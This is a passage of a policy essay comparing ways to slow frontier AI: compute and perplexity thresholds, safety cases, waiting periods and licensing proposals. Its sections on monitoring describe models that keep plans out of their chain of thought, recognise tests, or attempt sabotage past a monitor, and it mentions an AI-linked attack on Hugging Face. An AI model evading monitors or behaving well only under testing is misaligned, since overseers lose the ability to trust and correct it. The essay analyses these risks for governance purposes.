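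A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have prevented GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by outside estimates, while a ban at 10²⁷ would permit a run fifty times as large as GPT-4's. Miotti would also limit a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. The example cluster, with a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would exceed Miotti's limit and exactly equal Aguirre's.

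### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

The compute used to train notable AI models doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and early 2023, according to data in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Sevilla and Roldán, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing four to five times a year, which is about the same rate. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest run reaches today will soon cover many ordinary models.

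Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, with a range of 17 months to nearly four years across the confidence interval. Both growth estimates rest on data from before 2025 and may be too low for 2026, when AI was speeding up AI research.

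People who call for updating a compute threshold often don't specify whether to raise or lower it. Growth in compute is a reason to raise it, growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it, and the choice depends on what the threshold is for. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the purpose of the EU's threshold as capturing the most advanced models, which implies raising it as the frontier moves. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so they would lower the threshold whenever a developer achieved the same performance with less compute.

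Efficiency gains also mean that a hard cap on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose that every country froze the largest permitted run at its present size. Before the freeze, compute doubles about twice a year and efficiency about 1.5 times a year. Multiply the two together and the result, often called effective compute, doubles 3.5 times a year. Under the cap only efficiency grows, so the pace falls to

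1.5 / 3.5 ≈ 43%

of what it was, or between 30% and 55% across Ho and colleagues' range. Gaining one extra year before a danger 6 to 12 months away requires cutting the pace to between a third and a half, so a worldwide cap might come close to achieving what Amodei wants.

This crude estimate assumes that capability follows effective compute and that researchers under a cap would find new efficiencies as fast as before. They might find fewer because they could no longer test ideas at larger scales, or more because their AI models help them search. The second possibility is serious because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

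### What a count of training compute leaves out

*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must require large clusters that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must be harmless. Developers could avoid monitoring by spreading a training run across many small sites. Reinforcement learning suits this better than pretraining because the sites exchange fewer parameter updates, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. A government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but it would then monitor many more people with no interest in frontier AI.

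Reinforcement learning is a problem mainly for the 6 × *P* × *D* formula. The model uses compute to produce its many attempts, even those that lead to no change in the parameters. The hardware formula includes that compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the EU's version and counts every reinforcement-learning stage, including the 32 chips that ran another model to grade the answers. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

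The Commission's rules are looser for later changes to a model. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company could therefore use more compute than the AI Act's threshold on further reinforcement learning without taking on new duties as a provider.

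The Commission also exempts experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to describe a finished model, but these experiments produce the efficiency gains that make the threshold obsolete. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when an AI model runs the experiment and learns the lesson.

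The thresholds also exclude inference, the running of a model after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses enough inference, but gives no measurement for this hundredfold reduction. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give more modest examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. With a new inference technique, a Qwen model of only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues accept that extra inference can replace training only within limits.

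*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes an index that includes both kinds of compute,

*a* log(training compute) + *b* log(inference compute),

where *a* and *b* are weights. If the weights were equal, ten times the inference would make up for a tenth of the training. The index makes sense as a description of what a model can do, but it would make a poor trigger. The user decides how much inference to spend on each question, so a regulator cannot know the second term when training ends.

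Inference matters even more when the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose the example cluster finishes training and then runs the 400-billion-parameter model at 4% utilisation, a tenth of the earlier figure, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. It produces

(4 × 10¹⁸) / (2 × 4 × 10¹¹) = 5 million tokens per second,

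enough for 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The company could put all of them to work on AI research without adding a single FLOP to the training total.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can keep a capable model well below the compute threshold. Suppose the example model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the data takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model takes 2.4 × 10²³. The total is less than a fifth of the EU threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. If the data were public, the compute used to generate them would not count either.

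*Scale or Reason?* (2025), which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, notes that reinforcement learning at that scale usually gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. However, distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it mostly helps developers who are behind. It therefore undermines a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities scarce more than a policy of slowing the frontier.

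### Revising the number or regulating the company

The AI Act obliges the Commission to update an outdated threshold when necessary, and the Commission can do so without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law. But in July 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force, the threshold had not changed. If frontier runs grew fourfold each year, they became about 16 times larger in that time, and a threshold that kept pace would be 1.6 × 10²⁶. Ansari's paper on hardware reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel that can change the limit quickly and recalibrate it with a broad set of capability tests. They distrust such tests, but would use them only to adjust the limit and would add a large safety margin.

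Others would use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Ansari's *Beyond Training* considers thresholds necessary for this purpose but insufficient to govern what happens after training. The EU's system already works somewhat like this, since a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold. A low threshold suits a filter, because examining a harmless model does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. A ban at the same level would outlaw a lot of useful work. Miotti and Aguirre avoid this conflict by using two thresholds, requiring a licence or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibiting training above 10²⁷.

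A compute threshold needs accurate figures even if it serves only as a filter. The Commission allows an error of 30% in a developer's estimate, so a run reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend adding rules for the company as a whole. A regulator could require a safety department, clear lines of responsibility, and an internal review whenever staff give a model much more time to reason or connect it to powerful new tools. Such rules apply however a model gains its capabilities. California's law already combines the two approaches, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed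 10²⁶ FLOP.

Rules for companies have weaknesses too. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that such rules don't work well once anyone can download a model, that licensing may protect established companies from competition, and that compliance can become mere paperwork. The rules they describe would also make a company more careful, but not necessarily slower.

A government could slow it by capping all the compute a company devotes to AI research, including failed experiments and the models its own staff use. This would cover the 100,000 copies in the example above. But much of a large company's compute goes to serving customers. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. An inspector would have to tell a customer's request from a researcher's when both run the same model on the same chips.

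## Limits set by capability, evidence or time

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with the same chips. A regulator could avoid this by basing the limit on what a model can do, on evidence that it is safe, or on the calendar. Each kind of limit needs its own trigger and release condition, and the three kinds have very different effects when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

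| Limit | Trigger | Release condition | If the danger is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | A model's score reaches an agreed level | Monitoring methods meet an agreed standard | Development stays below the threshold |
| Capability test | A test finds a dangerous ability | The developer has safeguards against that ability | Development continues |
| Safety case | A developer wants to start the next stage | A judge accepts the developer's argument | Development stops |
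| Waiting period | A developer finishes a new frontier model | A set number of days passes | The limit ends on schedule |

### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that AI developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limit on perplexity and other measurements. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's essay on superintelligence, where they call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ".

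A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in text held back from its training. If the right tokens in a passage of *N* tokens had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. Their product is 1/512, and the cube root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/8. The average negative logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the perplexity is its exponential, 8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is about 1/4, twice the geometric mean, because the one very low probability lowers the geometric mean much more.

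OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity on a fixed sample of its own internal code, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the right token an average probability of 37% and 40%. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, and says he does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants. He has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

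Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure, because it falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better method. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus calls it much better than compute alone for this reason, though possibly not the right measure for pacing. Developers can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop before a model reaches the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a capable model to test.

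### What the score says about danger

A model's perplexity does not show whether it is dangerous or safe. A model that predicts code well might repair software or break into it. Pachocki accepts that the score does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but he argues that new abilities have tended to appear as the score improved. Mowshowitz replies that almost everything about these models was improving over the same period, so the lower score may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

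Perplexity also misses much of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from one larger model, nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later training and from the shift to models that reason step by step. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted almost all of that progress. Both OpenAI essays say other evaluations should accompany perplexity, but neither names them.

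Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company's software cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 800. If their models predict the whole passage equally well, the second model's log-perplexity, which is the average prediction error per token, will be 25% higher. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. This score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same test data and the same way of cutting up text. For other companies, Mowshowitz quotes him as suggesting a measure that divides the prediction error by the length of the text in bytes.

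A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, do poorly on a test like OpenAI's, and teach the model to program afterwards. Any shared test would therefore need several kinds of text, chosen by an outsider.

Later thresholds are also hard to space. Text is never completely predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced thresholds would permit a bigger leap each time.

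Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation starts with a compute threshold but would eventually replace it with thresholds based on dangerous capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains how such a threshold can work. A developer names a "tripwire" in advance, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and commits to having specified protections in place if a model reaches it. Evaluators would mostly use inexpensive tests, backed by a "limit eval", the hardest and most realistic test they could run. For instance, an amateur might attempt, with the model's help, a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

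This kind of test is much more informative about danger than perplexity is, but only about dangers that somebody has thought of. Perplexity might indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities, but not which ones. It would be sensible to use the perplexity score to decide when to test more thoroughly, and the tests to decide what the developer has to fix.

### Why OpenAI starts with monitoring

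In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. Monitorability is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

One common method relies on the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers or acts. Another program checks this working for signs of misbehaviour. The method fails if the working leaves out what drives the model's behaviour, or if the model learns to keep its plans out of it. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing alignment to deteriorate further and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. He gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the milestone that would lift the first limit.

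There is good reason to put monitoring first, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, which makes its results on every other safety test harder to trust. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. A limit that depends on monitoring would hold capabilities back until monitoring caught up.

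The milestone needs a number before anyone can enforce it. Suppose that evaluators hide 300 examples of sabotage among a model's ordinary work and the monitor catches all of them. A monitor that missed 1% of cases would do this only about 5% of the time, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the evaluators could be fairly confident that the true miss rate was below 1%. But this would hold only for the kinds of sabotage they had planted. A more capable model might find other kinds, so evaluators would have to repeat the test with each new model, and a developer that had passed could later fail.

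### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case and get the regulator to accept it.

OpenAI's leaders have been moving towards something similar. In September 2026, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until AI companies had common safety standards, according to Exame. In his November essay, he adds that by the time the next generation of models is first used, developers should agree on how to evaluate the models and how to "red-team" their safety cases, or attack the arguments to find flaws.

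A safety case has to describe the system, where it will run, who will use it and which harms it might cause. For each serious harm, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause it, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Inability is usually the easiest to show, but that argument gets weaker as models improve. Arguments about safeguards depend heavily on monitoring. Trust is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

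Consider a developer that wants to run AI agents inside the company for six months. The agents will carry out 10 million tasks a month. The developer estimates that they attempt something seriously harmful in one task out of a million, and that its monitor misses 1% of these attempts. The expected number of missed attempts is

6 × 10⁷ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 0.6,

which means about a 45% chance of at least one. A careful judge would reject this case, even though both rates sound impressively low. The developer would also struggle to prove the first rate. To be 95% confident that harmful attempts are rarer than one in a million, it would need about 3 million test tasks without a single attempt, and it would have to show that the model had not recognised them as tests.

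The deadline for making the case also matters. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from predictions based on earlier models and from how securely it will contain the new one. Pachocki would set the deadline at first use, which would allow training to go ahead without a finished case. Amodei would require a risk assessment before training or internal use, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so "first use" should at least include testing.

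Someone then has to judge the case. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Amodei suggests evaluators who work for the government or for private organisations it licenses. A hostile column in Hot Air alleges that the likely auditors have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The allegation is sweeping, but few people are qualified to do this work and many of them know each other, so a regulator should at least require evaluators to disclose who funds them.

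Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements an unwilling company could not game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy as its real one. His doubt has some support in the history of safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and that the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly.

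### Whether anyone can judge a future model

Westover and Sheffield object to case-by-case regulation because they doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers, which is a more basic problem than weak auditing. Common Dreams quotes them as fearing that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That approval could itself do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have objected.

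Pachocki nearly concedes their premise when he says that he does not know what the next capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A safety case that covers only known dangers would not cover the surprises he expects.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers a possible reply, although it was written two years before their objection. Karnofsky also considers AI risk management immature, and says that research alone could easily take decades to fix this. He therefore wants companies to adopt rough commitments early, see where they go wrong and revise them often, much as they develop their products. This is a good way to learn from mistakes that people survive, but it is much less reassuring about a mistake that could make people lose control of AI, since nobody could revise the rules afterwards.

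Safety cases partly answer this objection. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, an honest judge should reject the case, and development stops. Under ordinary capability tests, the same uncertainty favours the developer. A safety-case rule, if followed strictly, might therefore restrain companies as much as Westover and Sheffield want. Their objection is strongest if judges come under pressure to approve models they don't understand, which seems likely when a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars.

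### Waiting periods

A waiting period does not require anyone to judge a model's dangers. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. According to Hot Air, he compares this limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and would probably allow narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety.

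If a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, or about 120 days, a 14-day wait takes up 12% of the cycle. A 60-day wait takes up half and a 90-day wait three quarters. The actual delay would be much shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one did, then *w* days of waiting accomplish what the new model would have helped to do in *w*/*s* days. The wait therefore delays the next model by

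*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. The table assumes that the cycle would last 120 days without a wait.

| Wait | Share of the cycle | Delay if the new model speeds up research by 30% | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 75% | 21 days | 45 days |

The delay would be even shorter if part of the wait overlapped with a pretraining run already under way. However long the wait, research would go no slower than it did with the previous model. If the new model speeds up research by 30%, then even if it were never used for research, the work would still go at 77% of the speed possible with it. The extra year Amodei wants would require slowing research to roughly half speed or less, which a waiting period can't do unless each new model at least doubles the speed of research.

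Andrew Yoon of CivAI is therefore right that waits of this length would not slow AI much in the near term. Common Dreams reports that he called them "too fast" and said Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. With a 30% speed-up, development would continue at about 85% of its unrestricted pace even under the 90-day wait. Each new model would still speed up research once its wait ended, so the gains would keep accumulating.

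Amodei has a partial answer, because the wait is mainly meant to prevent a runaway. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. If AI could design and train its own successor in a few days, a 90-day wait would limit a company to at most four generations a year, not far from today's three releases. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. The legal minimum would therefore be a meaningful safeguard against a runaway, but the voluntary version would provide little protection.

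Yoon's broader complaint about all of Amodei's proposals goes too far. Amodei also wants an agency to set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that exceed them without adequate safeguards. An agency that used this power firmly could slow development far more than any of the waits, but it would have to make the judgements that Westover and Sheffield consider impossible.

Companies could exploit the definition of a new model. Hot Air describes the legal wait as applying to a "significantly more capable" model, so a company might release a series of small upgrades instead. Five upgrades of 5% each compound to a 28% improvement, possibly without any of them triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that went through a wait. It would also have to decide when training ends, since a company could declare a model finished,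 begin the wait, and continue training it with reinforcement learning. The exception for safety work is harder to police, because a tool that finds faults in training software helps with both safety and capabilities.

### Choosing a release condition

A date is the easiest release condition to check, but a limit that depends only on a date will end even if evaluators have just discovered a serious fault. A milestone avoids this, but a temporary limit could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to reach the milestone. A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and requiring an accepted safety case. Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its delayed pretraining, which it will put off beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, though the company itself judges that progress.

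The regulator could also set itself a deadline for deciding whether to keep the limit and publishing its reasons. If it missed the deadline, the limit should stay in force, since otherwise a developer could escape it by dragging out the review. The developer would then need a right of appeal, so that the regulator could not block it by doing nothing.

Who may change the condition also matters. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached safety level ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having published those detailed warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for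 ASL-4. Karnofsky's approach needs companies to be free to revise their rules, and some revisions will be improvements. But when a company wants to loosen a condition it is about to fail, someone outside the company should have to agree.

In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman say their limits could loosen as "confidence" in safety, security and alignment techniques increases, but they do not say whose confidence counts. OpenAI's researchers, an outside evaluator and a government could look at the same monitoring results and disagree about whether they were good enough.

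## Giving someone the power to refuse

When a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the law determines whose judgment prevails. Under licensing, the regulator's does, because the activity is illegal until an authority approves it, so the developer has to make its case first. Under most other kinds of regulation, the developer can go ahead unless somebody stops it.

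### How a licence works

A developer applies for permission to do something specific, such as train a model of a stated size, run it inside the company or sell it. It submits evidence, which could be a safety case or the results of agreed tests. The authority examines the evidence, perhaps runs its own tests, and either refuses the application or approves it, with or without conditions. It might allow internal use for six months but forbid staff to connect the model to the internet. If the developer breaks a condition, or a later test reveals a danger, the authority can suspend or revoke the licence. The developer can appeal, usually to a court, and the law has to specify whether the activity stops during the appeal.

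The law also needs a rule for what happens when the agency misses a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration uses two different rules. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can start 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. OpenAI's proposal for AI and one of the bills in Congress both follow the first rule, so a developer could go ahead if the agency didn't act in time.

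Governments have weaker powers too. A disclosure law makes a company publish its safety policies or test results, which may embarrass the company but can't stop it. An audit law requires an outsider to check whether the company does what it promised. Unless the law bars the company from proceeding after a failed audit, the auditor can only report the failure.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone. If a start-up worth $5 billion releases a model that does $200 billion of damage, it loses at most 2.5% of that amount.

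A government can also wait for harm and then order the company to stop. This avoids interfering with harmless models, but the government has to notice the problem and justify its order while the model is still running.

| Power | Before training | Before internal use | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Can stop it, if training needs a licence | Can stop it, if internal use needs a licence | Can stop it by revoking the licence |
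| Disclosure | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Audit | Only if a failed audit bars the next step | Only if a failed audit bars the next step | Only if a failed audit bars further use |
| Liability | Deters only | Deters only | Deters, then compensates |
| Order after harm | Too late for the model that did the harm | Too late to prevent the first harm | Can stop further use |

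### What OpenAI asked for in 2023 and in 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the most detailed early case for such a system. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and that models can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them. Their proposal started with safety standards and a duty to report to regulators. Licensing would be one way to enforce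 the standards, for wide deployment and potentially for development. They thought it would be too burdensome for the models of 2023 and wanted to reserve it for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm.

OpenAI now asks for much less. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint also includes annual outside audits and liability for severe harms.

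OpenAI writes in the same document that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. Its plan would give elected officials much better information about the pace, including measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement. But it would give them no new way to change the pace, so an official who disliked what the measurements showed would have to go back to Congress for another law.

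Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which takes its title from the blueprint. She points out that the mandatory evaluation has force only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. She also objects that "severe risk" is undefined and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so CAISI would have to develop one with the same companies it would be measuring.

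Anthropic's framework, which came out eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. According to Hot Air, Amodei's November essay would extend this power to training and internal use, after a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules. This amounts to licensing if a company has to wait for the government's answer before proceeding. If the company can proceed in the meantime, the government has a veto only if it acts in time.

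### Who can refuse today

No American official has a general power to license frontier models. The 30-day government review in President Trump's June executive order is voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the government can stretch powers Congress gave it for other purposes, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

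The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the power to refuse with the companies themselves. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, according to InfoCom, that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

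State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As first passed, it would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that prohibition. Neither state has an official who approves models. OpenAI sees a consensus among these two laws and Illinois's SB 315, and the requirements it wants Congress to copy from the three states do not include licensing.

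According to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. They also want the court to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted both requests would limit OpenAI more tightly than any American regulator can. But the ruling would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could carry on.

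The European Commission has the broadest regulatory powers now in force. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, order recalls and impose fines. But developers do not need permission before releasing a model, so the Commission can refuse only by intervening. The AI Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore probably could not stop a training run, or a company in California that used a model only to build the next one.

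### The bills in Congress

The November midterms gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict licensing law is therefore unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind, perhaps because of an accident.

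On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House. It would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for a review of up to 60 days. MeriTalk reports that a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, which makes the review close to a licence. But the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

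Other lawmakers have announced bills without introducing them. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of safeguards is in place, according to a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). On 19 November three House members from both parties released an outline of a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The same day Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published changes to the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the summer. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

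Ted Lieu wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the fine for defying an emergency order at $20 million a day. That comes to $7.3 billion a year, about half a percent of Anthropic's value, which Hot Air puts at $1.5 trillion, so a large company could afford to disobey for some time. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, although Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in that attack.

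The table compares these proposals with OpenAI's blueprint, the Sanders–Casar bill and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

| Proposal | Who can refuse | What they can stop | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Nothing | The developer releases the model |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Release | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
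| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A system already on offer, after an incident | The system keeps running |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Development, internal use and release | Development continues |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Internal use and release | Development continues |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development and release | Development remains illegal |

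Only the Sanders–Casar bill creates a full licensing system, requiring approval before both development and release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and that the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The House version applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

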